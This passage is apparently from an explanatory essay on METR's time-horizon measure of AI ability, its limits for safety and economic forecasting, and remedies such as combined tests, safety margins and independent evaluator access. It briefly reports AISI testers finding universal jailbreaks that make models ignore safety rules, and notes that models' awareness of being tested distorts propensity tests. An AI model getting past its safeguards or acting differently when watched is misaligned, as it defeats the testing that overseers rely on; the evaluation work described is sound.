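Even a perfectly accurate software horizon would be the wrong measure for some decisions, such as those about biological misuse. Mowshowitz quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card on an exercise in which teams of experts worked on biology problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise also revealed poor judgment about which findings were new, a weakness that no one could have predicted from a programming score.

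The danger an ability poses also depends on the safeguards around it. Testers at AISI look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. When the institute's first trends report appeared, the UK government announced that the time testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Two models with the same time horizon can therefore pose different risks if one is easier to misuse.

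A system's time horizon also does not measure its willingness to cause harm. A longer horizon could make an attack by an agent more dangerous, but it does not make an attack more likely. METR has begun to explore tests of what models tend to do, as distinct from what they can do. Models' awareness of being tested affects these tests the most.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

People also use the horizon to predict how fast AI will change the economy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's abilities improve.

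In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. If discovery took three years and trials took seven, instant discovery would shorten the process by only 30%. Once discovery takes little time, the AI's measured ability could rise a hundredfold without shortening the process much more.

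Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Because they expect capable models to become widely available, they think society should put much more effort into resilience, its ability to withstand harm from AI.

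There is some earlier evidence for the gap between tests and use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal validation but failed in hospitals. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and some people who expect superintelligence soon wrote that high benchmark scores do not amount to the automation of real work. They also expected existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028.

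The argument about institutions is a strong objection to predicting a date for mass unemployment from METR's chart, but a weaker objection to using the chart for safety. A criminal with a capable agent does not have to wait for hospitals or regulators to change, and an AI company can use a new model for its own research long before anyone else adopts it. Automated research has bottlenecks too, such as computing power, but they are different from the ones that slow a hospital's adoption of AI.

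Kapoor and colleagues think most existing tests of progress towards self-improving AI rely too much on tasks that are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between models' results on such tasks and on open-ended work. They take automated research seriously and plan to test it regularly with open-ended tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

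### Deciding without measurements

METR concedes many of these objections in its January note and adds that it is unclear what a very long horizon means. An AI with a three-year horizon might replace a worker who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that could distinguish these cases.

Forecasts based on the time horizon can be even less certain. The note gives the example of the AI Futures Project's model, in which changing one assumption about how quickly doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little evidence to settle that assumption.

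METR still defends the long-run growth rate on software and research tasks. Horizons grew more than 20,000-fold, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even a fivefold error would hardly affect the conclusion that agents have improved enormously. That conclusion may be enough for a government deciding whether to hire more evaluators.

The growth rate can also mislead if people assume it will stay the same. The paper forecast that horizons would reach one working month in about 2030, and the note counts this forecast among the paper's successes. But horizons would reach that length in the summer of 2027 if they grew from the 40 hours reported in November 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months. An official who had planned for 2030 would have less than a year left instead of more than three. This error would make officials complacent, whereas critics of the chart mostly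 accuse it of causing alarm.

Without the measures, decision makers would have to rely on company announcements, impressions from daily use and staff surveys, which also have errors but come without confidence intervals. The UK government makes a modest case for measurement along these lines in its announcement of AISI's trends report, which is meant to give decision makers clear data about what AI systems can do and makes no policy recommendations. The case is persuasive when people know a measure's errors and take them into account. But a precise-looking number could be worse than no number if it discourages people from looking for other evidence.

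### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Helps most with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures together | Wrong measures and targeted training | Similar tests can fail in the same way |
| Safety margins | Imprecise scores and slow safeguards | Early and sometimes unnecessary costs |
| Stated ranges and rules | False precision and decisions after the fact | Readers may still repeat the middle number |
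| Independent access | Weak elicitation, selective evidence and hidden failures | Often depends on the company's consent |

Several measures can catch what one misses. If two tests each fail to detect a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If both use tidy programming tasks that developers train for, they may fail together, and the chance that both miss it could stay near 20%. The best second test is therefore one with different weaknesses, such as a judgment task that experts grade or a record of what agents do in real use. METR is considering how companies could track and investigate worrying behaviour outside tests. A company that acts when either test raises an alarm also gets more false alarms. If each test has a false alarm rate of 10%, the combined rate would be 19%, again assuming independent errors.

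Besides adding caution, margins can keep a trigger within the range a test can measure. METR considered its January 2026 suite unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could have used it to show that a model had just reached 40 hours. A trigger at seven hours would have been measurable. But the company would still not know how far beyond the trigger later models were, and staff who see the trigger reached long before any danger appears may stop taking it seriously.

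A company can reduce false precision by publishing the range and deciding in advance which end of it to compare with its threshold. This would answer Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody knows what result would have crossed a threshold. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, which would help specialists notice when the conversion into human time becomes doubtful. No rule written in advance can cover every kind of evidence, so a company would still need to explain any exception it made.

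Independent evaluators vary greatly in how much access they get. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither. METR could check far more in its later study inside Anthropic, but outsiders still could not see most of the key evidence. The UK's AISI tests leading systems before and after release, according to a government factsheet, so it can also look for problems that appear only once people are using a model.

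Naam wants companies to publish enough data for the public to judge for itself. He says OpenAI set the standard by releasing figures on its own agents' work, and he calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Publication would let critics test the evaluators' judgment as well as the company's. But some of the most informative evidence may also help competitors build stronger models, which is Anthropic's reason for withholding it. An evaluator with full access and a legal right to report its conclusions could check that evidence without revealing the methods, as long as the company could not end the arrangement because it disliked the result.
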